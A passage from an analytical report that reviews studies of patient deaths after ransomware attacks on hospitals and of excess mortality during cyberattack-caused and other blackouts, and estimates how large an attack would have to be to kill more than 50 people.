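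| Article, future victims | 3.64% | 1.40 (0.45) | none in abstract or appendix |

In the working paper, the first control group included all the general hospitals in the state outside the attacked region. For the article, the researchers narrowed it to matched hospitals, which reduced the sample from about 1.7 million admissions to 278,000. The estimate rose by two thirds while its standard error hardly changed, so the greater statistical significance of the published result comes from the larger estimate. Matching is a sensible improvement, but the result is less secure than its P value suggests because the estimate changes so much with the choice of controls.

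The estimated rise in mortality was larger for the 31 severe attacks, in which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, than across all attacks. This is some of the better evidence that the disruption itself caused the rise, since there is no obvious reason why an unrelated difference between hospitals would produce a larger rise in more disruptive attacks.

The working paper also covered patients admitted during the first week of an attack. Their in-hospital mortality rose by less, 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points, but this increase is harder to interpret because the hospitals had probably changed which patients they admitted.

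McGlave and colleagues also found that mortality rose by 2.20 to 2.27 points among Black patients, well above the average. Singh and Venkataramani found a similar racial disparity without any cyberattack. In 107,000 admissions to a large health system, in-hospital mortality rose for Black patients but not for White patients as hospitals filled up, and sick Black patients waited longer for care than healthy White patients.

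### Extra deaths or earlier deaths

The last column of the table is the main reason for doubt. Out of 1,000 Medicare patients in the working paper's first comparison, about 37 would ordinarily die in hospital and about 62 would die within 30 days. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that an attack would raise deaths in hospital by eight, to 45, but deaths within 30 days by only two, to 64.

One possible explanation is that the attacks brought deaths forward. A very ill patient who would have died two weeks after going home might instead die in hospital because of a drug error. That death would raise in-hospital mortality but not 30-day mortality, because the patient would have died within the 30 days anyway.

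Another possible explanation is that the attacks changed where people died. A dying patient who would normally move to a hospice might stay in the hospital because staff can't complete the paperwork without computers. The claims data would then show an extra in-hospital death, even though the patient died no sooner. In Straw and colleagues' review, one clinician needed six hours to move a patient to end-of-life care and obtain morphine, which suggests that such delays may happen. But this is one anecdote, and it would take many such delays to account for the whole rise.

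These explanations have different implications for the claim that ransomware kills. An attack is a but-for cause of a death if it brings the death forward by two weeks, but not if it only keeps a dying patient in hospital. A count of excess deaths over 30 days would record none in either case.

Alternatively, the extra deaths may have been real and lasting, but the 30-day data were too noisy to show them. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.17-point estimate runs from about −0.8 to 1.2 points, so it includes both zero and 0.77, what the estimate would be if every additional patient who died in hospital would otherwise have survived the month. The same is true with the second control group. The lack of a statistically significant rise in 30-day mortality is therefore weak evidence that there was no rise, although all four 30-day estimates in the table are well below the in-hospital ones.

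How the researchers measured 30-day mortality may also matter. The main text of the working paper counts the 30 days from discharge, but the notes under its tables count them from admission. If the notes are right, the measure would miss some deaths that an attack caused. The sample includes patients admitted up to five weeks before the attack, and a patient who had already been in hospital for 31 days when it began could not have counted as a 30-day death.

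The published article does little to settle this. Its abstract and all the appendix tables of mortality effects give only in-hospital mortality, although the note under one table still mentions deaths within 30 days. A 30-day estimate using the matched hospitals would be more informative than the earlier 30-day estimate, especially if the researchers counted the days from the start of the attack. For now, there is fairly good evidence that an attack makes patients more likely to die in hospital, but much weaker evidence that most of those who died as a result would otherwise have survived for long.

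### Neighbouring hospitals

About 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021, but McGlave and colleagues estimated that the attacks affected one in four hospital markets. Total emergency visits in a market hardly changed during an attack, so nearby hospitals took in nearly all the patients the attacked hospital lost.

*Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found the same pattern in California. The study covered eight attacks that disrupted 15 hospitals between 2014 and 2020, according to *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* (Gotkine, 2024). Healthcare Dive reported that emergency visits and admissions at the attacked hospitals fell by more than 8% in the first week and more than 16% in the second, while emergency visits rose at nearby hospitals.

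On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a group of four hospitals in San Diego that handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two neighbouring emergency departments that belonged to a different group. They compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

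Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by 35%, from 1,741 to 2,354, and the median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 minutes to 31. The number of patients who left before a clinician saw them more than doubled, from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes also more than doubled, from 22 to 47. But stroke patients did not wait longer for a brain scan, and the few who received clot-dissolving drugs got them about as quickly as before. The staff seem to have prioritized their most urgent stroke patients while others waited longer.

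Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths and had no control group. Daily visits were still almost 10% above their earlier level in the month after the attack, so some of the increase may have been due to seasonal change or recovery from the pandemic. The surge in ambulances is harder to explain this way because it largely subsided once the attacked hospitals recovered.

*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of the same two hospitals over the same 12 weeks, did report survival. Among patients whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function in the month before the attack, 1 of 22 during the attack, and 5 of 12 in the month after.

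The fall from 40% to 4.5% is large and statistically significant, but it depends on very few patients. If three more of the 22 had recovered well, the rate during the attack would have been 18%. Four of the 22 survived to leave hospital, most of them with serious brain damage. The fall in survival itself was not statistically significant for this group, and became so only when Pham and colleagues added patients whose hearts had stopped inside the hospital. Among all cardiac arrests, nine of 21 patients survived before the attack and seven of 38 during it.

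The patients may also have been different. Only 21% of those during the attack had a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct, compared with 33% before it and 47% afterwards, and people with such rhythms are more likely to survive. Pham and colleagues suspected that diversions had delayed treatment, but they had incomplete data on ambulance journeys and did not know how long each patient's heart had been stopped or whether a bystander had attempted resuscitation. The study is a good reason to look at cardiac arrests during other attacks, but it can't establish how many people this attack killed.

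In the much larger Medicare data, Neprash and colleagues found no rise in mortality at neighbouring hospitals. For patients already in hospitals in the same referral region, the estimated change was 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.15. This is only indirect evidence against the San Diego results, because patients already in hospital are less exposed to a crowded emergency department than those arriving by ambulance, and a sharp rise in deaths among a few cardiac arrest patients would barely change the average across all inpatients. However, the working paper also found no increase among patients who entered neighbouring hospitals during the first week of an attack. If attacks cause deaths at neighbouring hospitals, they are probably concentrated among a small number of emergencies in which a few minutes' delay can be fatal.

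Diverting patients could be more dangerous in rural areas because they have to travel further. In *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*, the Minnesota team found that admissions in the first week of an attack fell by similar amounts at rural and urban hospitals (14.7% and 16.9%). But Straw and colleagues note that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals. Neprash has since begun a study of rural hospitals and of safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor and uninsured patients, according to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026).

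### WannaCry

WannaCry, the best-known attack on hospitals, produced no measurable rise in deaths at the time. The ransomware spread around the world on 12 May 2017 and infected 34 of the trusts that run NHS hospitals and other health services in England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared these with uninfected trusts. Admissions at the infected trusts fell by about 6% that week, and five diverted ambulances, but the study found no difference in emergency department deaths. Across England, 310 people died in emergency departments that week, slightly below the weekly average for that spring.

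WannaCry disrupted hospitals for far less time than the San Diego attack because a researcher found a way to stop it spreading on the day it appeared. The study also didn't count patients who died after moving from the emergency department to a ward, and the Minnesota team found an increase in those deaths. Even for emergency departments, the confidence interval was 0.1 deaths per trust per day in either direction, which is consistent with roughly 20 more or 20 fewer deaths over a week across all the infected trusts. Ghafur and colleagues called mortality a crude measure of harm.

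*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a later study of English hospitals, appears to suggest the opposite. It found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored higher than others on a standardized mortality index in 2017. The study mainly examined whether hospitals could see family doctors' records, and included WannaCry as one of several other factors. The association comes from comparing different hospitals, not the same hospitals before and after the attack, and about a week of disruption is unlikely to have noticeably raised a hospital's mortality over a year. A more likely explanation is that hospitals with outdated computers also had other problems that affected patients.

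### Heart attacks after data breaches

Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) describes a study by Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann of patient care after data breaches, using records from more than 3,000 American hospitals between 2012 and 2016. After a breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, a test of the heart's electrical activity that guidelines say they should have within ten minutes. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by 23 to 36 per 10,000 patients, enough to cancel about a year of progress in treating heart attacks, according to HIPAA Journal. The increase built up over about three years before tapering off.

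Most of these breaches did not shut down a hospital. The records include lost laptops and staff looking at files without permission, neither of which would stop a doctor from ordering a test. Because the delays lasted so long, the researchers attributed them to security measures that hospitals introduced after the breaches, such as longer passwords and computers that log staff out sooner. They could not tell which measure was responsible, or whether the breached hospitals had changed in other ways at the same time.

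The study is therefore poor evidence of how many people ransomware kills, though journalists and advocates sometimes cite it for that purpose. It does raise the possibility of later deaths. Hospitals also tighten their security after ransomware, and if the new measures slow emergency care, some patients could die long after the computers are working again. The Minnesota team's mortality estimates cover only patients who were in hospital when the attack began or who arrived during its first week, so they would not include those deaths.

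### Surveys by security companies

In a 2021 survey sponsored by the cybersecurity company Censinet, almost a quarter of the healthcare organizations hit by ransomware in the previous two years said their death rates had risen afterwards, according to The Verge Today's *Hospitals say cyberattacks increase death rates and delay patient care*. The survey is weak evidence regardless of who paid for it, and Censinet has a commercial interest in hospitals worrying about cyberattacks.

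Hospital staff can't easily notice an effect as large as the Minnesota team estimated. In 2019, the average hospital in the attacked group admitted about 3,300 Medicare patients, of whom 3.1% died there, or about two a week. An increase of a third would add less than one death a week, and the weekly number often changes by one or two by chance. For the same reason, if every organization in the survey had counted its deaths before and after an attack, close to half would have found an increase even if ransomware were harmless. The survey's "almost a quarter" more likely reflects respondents' impressions than a count of deaths, and it doesn't show how many patients died.

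## How many hospitals an attack would have to hit to kill more than 50 people

A single attack could exceed the casualty threshold if it hit enough hospitals, even if the rise in deaths at each one were too small for staff to notice. The mortality estimates of Neprash and colleagues imply that an ordinary ransomware attack would have to hit roughly 80 to 120 average American hospitals at once to kill more than 50 of their Medicare patients. If other patients count too and the outage is long, about 15 hospitals might be enough. In 2024, one attack in Romania disrupted more than 100 hospitals because they shared a records system.

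### The basic calculation

This calculation combines figures from Neprash and colleagues with one assumption from outside their study, that Medicare patients stay in hospital for five days on average. Neprash and colleagues did not publish the calculation themselves.

Exceeding the threshold through deaths alone takes 51 of them. With in-hospital mortality 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points higher, an attack would have to catch about 3,600 to 4,000 patients already in hospital. The attacked hospitals averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions in 2019. The number of patients in a hospital at any time is the number admitted per day multiplied by the average stay in days, which gives:

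- Medicare patients present = 3,334 ÷ 365 × 5 ≈ 46
- Extra deaths per hospital = 46 × 0.0127 to 46 × 0.0140 ≈ 0.58 to 0.64
- Hospitals needed = 51 ÷ 0.64 to 51 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 80 to 88

The Minnesota team's totals suggest that this is slightly too low. ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, a security company's blog post, quotes the team's early estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. That is less than one death for each of the 74 attacks. The attacks hit 163 hospitals, so at that rate an attack would have to hit about 125 to 200 hospitals to kill 51 people. The article's later total of 69 to 76 deaths lowers the range to about 110 to 120 hospitals.

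The difference comes from the number of patients. Dividing any of these totals by the matching rise in mortality gives about 5,400 patients exposed to an attack, or 33 per hospital instead of 46. Perhaps the average stay was under four days, or the hospitals were emptier than in 2019 because most of the attacks happened during the pandemic. The lower figure is probably more accurate because it reflects the patients in the data.

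The mortality estimates are also imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals alone would widen the range from 80 to 88 hospitals to about 50 to 270. Counting only the deaths of patients who would otherwise have survived the month would raise the number to roughly 400 to 650 hospitals, based on the working paper's 30-day estimates, which are small and statistically insignificant.

### Other patients and longer outages

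The basic calculation leaves out many of the people an attack could kill. The table starts with 46 Medicare patients per hospital and adds some of those left out. Starting with 33 would raise the number of hospitals in the first row to about 110 to 120, and the numbers in the other rows by less.

| Deaths included | Extra deaths per hospital | Hospitals needed for 51 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients already in hospital | 0.58–0.64 | 80–88 |
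| Also Medicare patients admitted in the first week | 0.80–0.92 | 56–64 |
| Also an equal number of deaths among all other patients | 1.6–1.8 | 28–32 |
| All of these, with four weeks of disruption | 2.9–3.5 | 15–18 |

The second row covers patients admitted during the first week of an attack. It uses the less certain rise in the risk of death, 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points, from the working paper by Neprash and colleagues. An average attacked hospital would normally admit 64 Medicare patients in a week. If an attack cut admissions by a fifth, 51 patients would face the higher risk, and 0.2 to 0.3 more of them would be expected to die.

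The figure for other patients is a guess. Doubling the deaths to include them may give too high a total, because younger people die in hospital much less often. But the data also leave out older people with private Medicare plans, who are probably about as vulnerable as those in the study.

The last row assumes that each week of disruption is as dangerous to new patients as the first. But staff may get better at working on paper, which would make the later weeks safer, and outages as long as San Diego's seem to be unusual. The estimate of 15 to 18 hospitals is therefore for an unusually bad attack.

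The number of hospitals depends on an attack's severity as well as its length. At the working paper's highest estimate for severe attacks, 1.87 points, the figure in the first row would fall to 60 hospitals, with no other patients included.

### Attacks on hospital chains and national services

The largest attack in the Minnesota data, on Universal Health Services in 2020, hit 22 hospitals, and the second largest, on the Hackensack health system, hit 11. For 22 hospitals, the basic calculation predicts 13 or 14 extra deaths among Medicare patients. Including other patients and the first week's admissions raises the estimate to between 35 and 40. The total would pass 50 only if the disruption lasted a month at all 22 hospitals.

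Later attacks hit larger chains. In 2022, ransomware hit CommonSpirit Health, the second-largest hospital chain in the United States, and emergency nurses at one of its hospitals in Washington state reportedly called 911 because they were "drowning" in patients. In 2024, ransomware hit Ascension, which ran about 140 hospitals. If that attack had affected all of them as badly as an average attack in the Minnesota study, it would have killed about 60 to 90 Medicare patients.

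This prediction is based on averages, and Ascension's hospitals may have coped better or worse. But a toll of that size would be easy to miss, because it would amount to less than one extra death per hospital, spread over several weeks. In an ordinary week, about 280 Medicare patients would die at 140 hospitals with the mortality rate of those in the study. An attack may therefore already have exceeded the threshold without anyone being able to identify 50 people it killed.

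The 2021 attack on Ireland's national health service was closer to the last row of the table. Ransomware disabled all of the service's clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. For 50 hospitals of average American size, the basic calculation predicts about 30 deaths, and including other patients raises the total well above 50. Irish hospitals differ from American ones in size and in the patients they admit, so these figures are only a rough guide to what happened in Ireland.

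### What WannaCry can and cannot rule out

WannaCry should be a good test of whether an attack on many hospitals would kill more than 50 people, because it struck dozens of English hospital trusts on the same day. Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in emergency department deaths. Across England, there were about 11 fewer of these deaths than expected during the WannaCry week, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 fewer to 27 more. It is therefore very unlikely that there were more than 50 extra deaths in emergency departments that week.

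But most people who die in hospital die on a ward, and the study did not count those deaths. An average English trust admitted 107 emergency patients a day, far more than the nine Medicare patients at an average attacked hospital in the American study. If each patient stayed five days, the 34 infected trusts would have had about 18,000 emergency inpatients at any time. The true number was probably lower, since the infected trusts may have included mental health and ambulance services.

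If a quarter of those 18,000 had been as vulnerable as the American Medicare patients, and WannaCry had harmed them as much as an average attack on an American hospital, about 60 would have died. A study of emergency departments would have missed nearly all of those deaths.

WannaCry was probably much less harmful than that. The health department heard about it at 1 p.m. on a Friday and declared a major incident by 4 p.m., and a researcher stopped the spread that evening. Infected trusts lost access to computers and to equipment such as MRI scanners, and staff went back to reporting blood results on paper. Emergency admissions at those trusts fell by 4% over the following week. Planned admissions fell by 9%, and nearly all of that drop was in day cases, so hospitals seem to have put off mostly their less urgent work. Total admissions fell only a quarter to a third as much as in the first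 week of an average American attack. If deaths rose in proportion to lost admissions, there would have been 15 to 20 by the same calculation, instead of 60.

Other records from the time don't establish whether the attack killed anyone. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending in Britain, said NHS organizations had reported no harm to patients. But as Ghafur and colleagues point out, staff whose computers were down could not have filed the usual electronic reports. The infected trusts cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. The NHS as a whole cancelled urgent appointments for at least 139 patients with possible cancer. If any of them died because of a late diagnosis, it would have been months or years later.

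The later English study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* by Zhang and colleagues, linked WannaCry to a rise of 7.3 points in hospitals' mortality index for 2017. The researchers said the association needed further investigation. The size of the rise is another reason to doubt that the attack caused it. If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, as is usual, 7.3 points over a year is nearly four weeks' worth of deaths. For a single week of disruption to cause that, almost five times as many patients as usual would have had to die that week.

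### Shared suppliers

To disrupt 80 independent hospitals one at a time, attackers would have to break into 80 networks, and a court might not treat the result as a single incident. Attacking a supplier that all 80 depend on would be easier, and the danger would depend on what the company supplies. Losing electronic records affects almost every inpatient at once and most closely resembles the situation in the Minnesota study.

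Romania came closest to this in February 2024. Attackers encrypted a hospital information system used across the country, including data at 26 hospitals, according to CPO Magazine. Another 79 hospitals disconnected their systems to contain the infection. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, also counted more than 100 affected healthcare facilities. If all 105 hospitals had been affected as much as the average attacked American hospital, the basic calculation would give 61 to 67 deaths, compared with 15 to 17 for only the 26 with encrypted data. The true effect was probably closer to the lower estimate, because a hospital that disconnects as a precaution still has its data and can reconnect once the danger passes.

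An attack on a software supplier can disrupt far fewer hospitals than the supplier's market share suggests, because an attacker who breaks into the company does not automatically reach every copy of its software. About 70% of Dutch hospitals use ChipSoft's records system. When ransomware hit ChipSoft in April 2026, the company cut connections to several of its platforms as a precaution, including a patient portal and a mobile app, The Record reported. But ChipSoft said that institutions running its software themselves, or paying someone else to run it, were unaffected. These included the Princess Máxima Center (2026), whose patient portal runs on another hospital's servers.

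If an attack on a supplier disables most hospitals in one area, the table may underestimate the deaths. Nearby hospitals could take diverted patients during the attacks in the Minnesota data and during WannaCry, but a region whose hospitals all share a records system might have nowhere to send its ambulances. An attack on 30 neighbouring hospitals could therefore kill more people than one on 80 hospitals scattered across a continent. Ghafur and colleagues estimated that if WannaCry had infected every trust, emergency departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients in a week, but did not know where those patients would have gone.

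Laboratories more often serve a whole region. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists the services affected by the attack on the London laboratory: two large hospital groups, a third hospital trust, a mental health trust, community nurses and family doctors in six boroughs. Doctors there could still read their patients' records, so the attack mainly endangered people who needed blood or a quick test result.

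Payment companies serve many more hospitals, but an attack on a payment company does less damage to each hospital. Change Healthcare, which ransomware hit in February 2024, processed insurance claims and payments for hospitals, clinics and pharmacies across the United States. Hospitals still had their records and monitors, so the Minnesota estimates don't apply. The greater danger was probably that patients would go without medicines because a pharmacy could not confirm their insurance. Measures of in-hospital mortality would not include anyone who died at home for that reason.

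Hospitals may not know in advance which outside companies their patients depend on. Neprash, Dameff and Tully (2024) warned that everyday patient care may rely on outside organizations, and suggested that clinicians work closely with security staff. In France, a security incident on 2 November 2026 at a maker of refrigeration equipment affected the controls of cold rooms at three sites of the national blood service (Healthcare in Europe, 2026, *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare*). Later that month, a suspected ransomware attack forced the University Hospital of Guadeloupe to postpone surgery and suspend some cancer treatments, and investigators were looking into whether the hackers got in through an IT supplier (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*).

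### How many serious injuries to add

The figures above leave out serious injuries, so they may overstate the number of hospitals needed. The Synnovis attack provides the best evidence of how much injuries matter, because the NHS reviewed the harm patient by patient. A year after the attack, managers had confirmed nearly 600 incidents, 170 of which harmed patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025). Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) gives two earlier counts.

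| Count | Severe harm | Moderate harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local NHS board, November 2024 | none reported | 5 | 114 |
| NHS data obtained by Bloomberg, reported January 2025 | 2 | 11 | more than 120 |
| NHS harm review, 2025 | 1 | 14 | 155 |

The NHS classes harm as severe if, for instance, the patient suffers permanent harm, needs life-saving care or may have a shorter life as a result, according to The Independent's *170 patients harmed as a result of cyber attack*. This is close to what most people would call a serious injury. The one severe case and the death described earlier each led to a safety investigation at King's College Hospital. They may well involve the same patient, though this is unconfirmed. The review therefore found one or two people the attack may have helped to kill or seriously injure. Adding every case of moderate harm brings the total to 15 or 16, and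 it passes 50 only if cases of low harm are also counted.

These counts are probably too low. Harm is counted only if somebody notices it, connects it with the attack and files a report, which is difficult when the harm is a slightly later diagnosis. The attack also continued to disrupt care for months. In its sixteenth week, the two main hospital groups postponed six outpatient appointments and five procedures because of it, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

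If a larger attack severely injured one survivor for every patient it killed, the basic estimate would fall from 80–88 hospitals to 40–44. It could fall much further if a court accepted moderate harm as serious injury. With 14 such cases for every death, four deaths would be enough to exceed the threshold. But the 14-to-1 ratio comes from a single attack with one known death, and an attack on hospital records could injure patients in quite different proportions from an attack on a laboratory.

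## Attacks on electricity and heating

A power cut affects people at home as well as in hospital, so an attack on the grid could harm far more people than an attack on hospital computers. But the well-documented cyberattacks on power and heating have usually cut supply for a few hours, and for two days at most. Nobody has publicly attributed a death to one. Blackouts with other causes suggest that, in mild or warm weather, an attack would probably have to cut power to four to six million people for a day to kill more than 50 of them. In severe cold, cutting power to about a third as many people might be enough.

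### From an intrusion to a death

Attackers who break into a power company's computers endanger people only if they also cut the power and it stays off long enough to cause harm. Most hospitals have generators, but many people who depend on electric medical equipment live at home. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses such equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

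Power cuts also endanger people who don't rely on medical equipment. Lifts stop, and so do the pumps that supply water to buildings of more than six floors, as *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes. A frail person may have to climb many flights of stairs, or stay upstairs without water or medicine. Ambulances take longer to arrive and pharmacies close, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Some people run a generator or burn fuel indoors and die of carbon monoxide poisoning. In very hot or cold weather, homes gradually become dangerous.

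A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the number of deaths:

D = N × T × r

- D is the number of extra deaths.
- N is the number of people who lose supply.
- T is the average time they go without it, in hours.
- r is the added risk of death per person for each hour without supply.

N × T is the number of person-hours lost. For example, if 100,000 people lose power for ten hours, that is a million person-hours. Weather and backup power both affect r. It is higher in a freezing city where few people have another source of heat than in a mild one where most medical equipment has batteries.

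In the known attacks, r has usually mattered little because the attackers caused no outage or only a short one. In Poland, the attackers failed to cut off anyone's power or heat. In Ukraine, attackers cut the power, but engineers soon restored it by operating equipment manually.

### Attacks in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, a cyberattack on three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine caused the world's first blackout from a cyberattack, according to Power Magazine's *U.S. Cybersecurity Super Team Reveals How Attackers Prompted Ukraine Blackouts*. An American government team found that about 225,000 customers lost power. A customer is usually a household or business with its own connection, so this could mean more than half a million people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives a figure of more than 230,000 residents and says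 the outage lasted up to six hours in some areas. The operators had to switch to manual control to restore power, and the attack limited their operations long afterwards, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton.

The next attack, in Kyiv in December 2016, caused a much shorter outage. The power went out at 11:53 p.m. and was back by 1:05 a.m., with the temperature around −1°C (C4ISRNET, 2017). The outage cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption at that time of night, according to the news agency UNIAN, and a University of Plymouth blog put the number of people affected at 100,000 to 200,000. Engineers switched to manual operation and began restoring power after 30 minutes, according to Security Affairs' *A new Ukraine power outage may have been caused by hackers*.

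The security company Mandiant concluded that Russian hackers caused a blackout at a Ukrainian energy facility in October 2022, but it did not disclose the facility's location, how long the blackout lasted or how many people it affected. Russia also fired missiles at the facility's city that day, causing emergency shutdowns that lasted several hours. Mandiant told The Record, in *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes*, that it could not separate the effects of the hack from those of the missiles. Even if researchers found excess deaths in the city, they could not tell how many the hackers had caused.

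In January 2024, a cyberattack cut off heating and hot water in Lviv, in western Ukraine. Ukraine's security service said the attack affected more than 600 households and that the heating company quickly restored service, according to The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*. The security company Dragos described a much larger disruption, affecting 600 apartment buildings for almost two days in sub-zero temperatures, according to SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City's Residents Without Heating*.

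Local media said the disruption affected a district of about 100,000 people. That fits Dragos's figure better, since it would mean about 170 people per building, whereas 600 households would be only about 1,500 people. The security service also had a wartime reason to play down the damage, though Dragos had a reason to emphasize the damage because it sells protection against such attacks.

None of these accounts mentions a death, but one or two extra deaths would be hard to notice, because about 20 of every half a million Ukrainians die on an ordinary day.

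### Poland and later attacks

The attackers in Poland chose a more dangerous time, striking during snowstorms and low temperatures on 29 December 2025. They attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), published by Poland's national cyber-incident team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but continued to generate electricity, and the heating plant's security software blocked the attack.

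In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, had also been attacked in December 2025. The attackers got much further there than at the larger plant, and shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, and residents kept their heating, as they had at the larger plant.

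In April 2026, Sweden's civil defence minister described a similar case, saying that a pro-Russian group had carried out a failed attack on a heating plant in western Sweden the previous year (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

The most disputed case is the blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Unnamed American officials told the *New York Times* that a cyberattack had cut the power. Power returned to most of the city within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was captured had none for up to three days, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*. *The Latin Times* reported that the planners chose the early hours partly to limit the danger to civilians.

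Physical damage may have caused the three-day outages. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of serious damage to at least three substations. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that little is known about what the American military's cyber forces did. If hackers caused the brief outage and physical damage caused the long ones, Caracas fits the pattern in Ukraine, where power came back within hours of a cyberattack.

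Other incidents in 2026 mostly affected offices and websites. An intrusion at an electric cooperative in Colorado disrupted billing and telephones, according to DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026). In early December, hackers defaced the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor, which residents were using to cope with outages from Russian strikes (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*).

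According to a press report in late November, a cyberattack blacked out several Israeli cities, but Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) found no confirmation of the cause. On 7 December, the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that an Iran-linked group was becoming more destructive and had begun a campaign against the American energy sector (Geller, 2026, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers*).

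### How many people blackouts kill

Since known cyberattacks have caused only small or short outages, the best evidence on r comes from blackouts with other causes. Three large ones happened in different weather: mild in Spain and Portugal, hot in New York and freezing in Texas.

#### Spain and Portugal, 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The outage lasted about ten hours, and 55% of Spain's electricity supply was back by 10:55 p.m. The Spanish grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day, and an official report in June gave a technical cause, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency services.

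Officials confirmed only eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight involved fires or fumes from improvised sources of light, heat or power. Two studies have since estimated the number of excess deaths.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system, which collects death registrations covering 94% of the population and models how many deaths to expect. It found no excess deaths on the day of the blackout, 84 the next day and 83 the day after. Over the three days, there were 147 more deaths than expected, with a 95% confidence interval from 35 fewer to 330 more.

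To see whether this was unusual, they calculated the three-day excess for 162 days at the same time of year in 2025 and five earlier years. The blackout's excess ranked twelfth, so a rise of this size is uncommon but does happen without a national blackout.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used a more elaborate model, which they fitted to deaths from 2010 until the day before the blackout, leaving out the worst weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. In simplified form, it is

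log(μ) = β₀ + β₁H + f(temperature) + region + weekday + season + trend

Here μ is the expected death rate, H is 1 on a public holiday and 0 otherwise, β₀ and β₁ are constants, and f allows for the effects of temperature over the previous three weeks. Multiplying μ by the population gives the number of deaths expected without a blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou tried three versions of the trend and chose the one that best predicted deaths in the weeks before the blackout.

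They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the three days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them. Weather is an unlikely explanation, because it was mild and the model adjusts for temperature. The two studies are not independent evidence, since both analyzed much the same Spanish deaths. Their results also differ on who was most affected, as García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84.

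Konstantinoudis and Riou describe their estimate as a 2.4% increase, which seems too low. According to García-García and colleagues, Spain would normally have had about 3,480 deaths in three days, so 167 more would be an increase of nearly 5%.

Over the whole week, the estimated number of excess deaths in Spain fell to 72, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths to 319 more. This may be because the blackout killed very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later. The week also includes several days after the power came back, and ordinary variation on those days could hide a real increase.

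In Portugal, the estimate over three days was six extra deaths, with an interval from 65 fewer to 73 more. The Spanish rate would predict about 37 extra deaths in Portugal, which has roughly 10 million people compared with about 45 million in mainland Spain. That is well within the interval, so the contrast between the two countries is weaker than it appears.

#### New York, 2003

The August 2003 blackout affected 55 million people in the United States and Canada, including all of New York City, which then had over eight million residents. Fox News reported that most of the city was dark for only about a day.

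Anderson and Bell estimated in *Lights Out* that the blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in the city. They modelled daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, day of the week, season and long-term trends, and measured how far deaths on the blackout days departed from the model. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reported an overall rise of 28%. Together, these percentages imply that about 80 of the 90 deaths were not accidents, so an official list of people killed in fires, falls and crashes would have missed most of the deaths.

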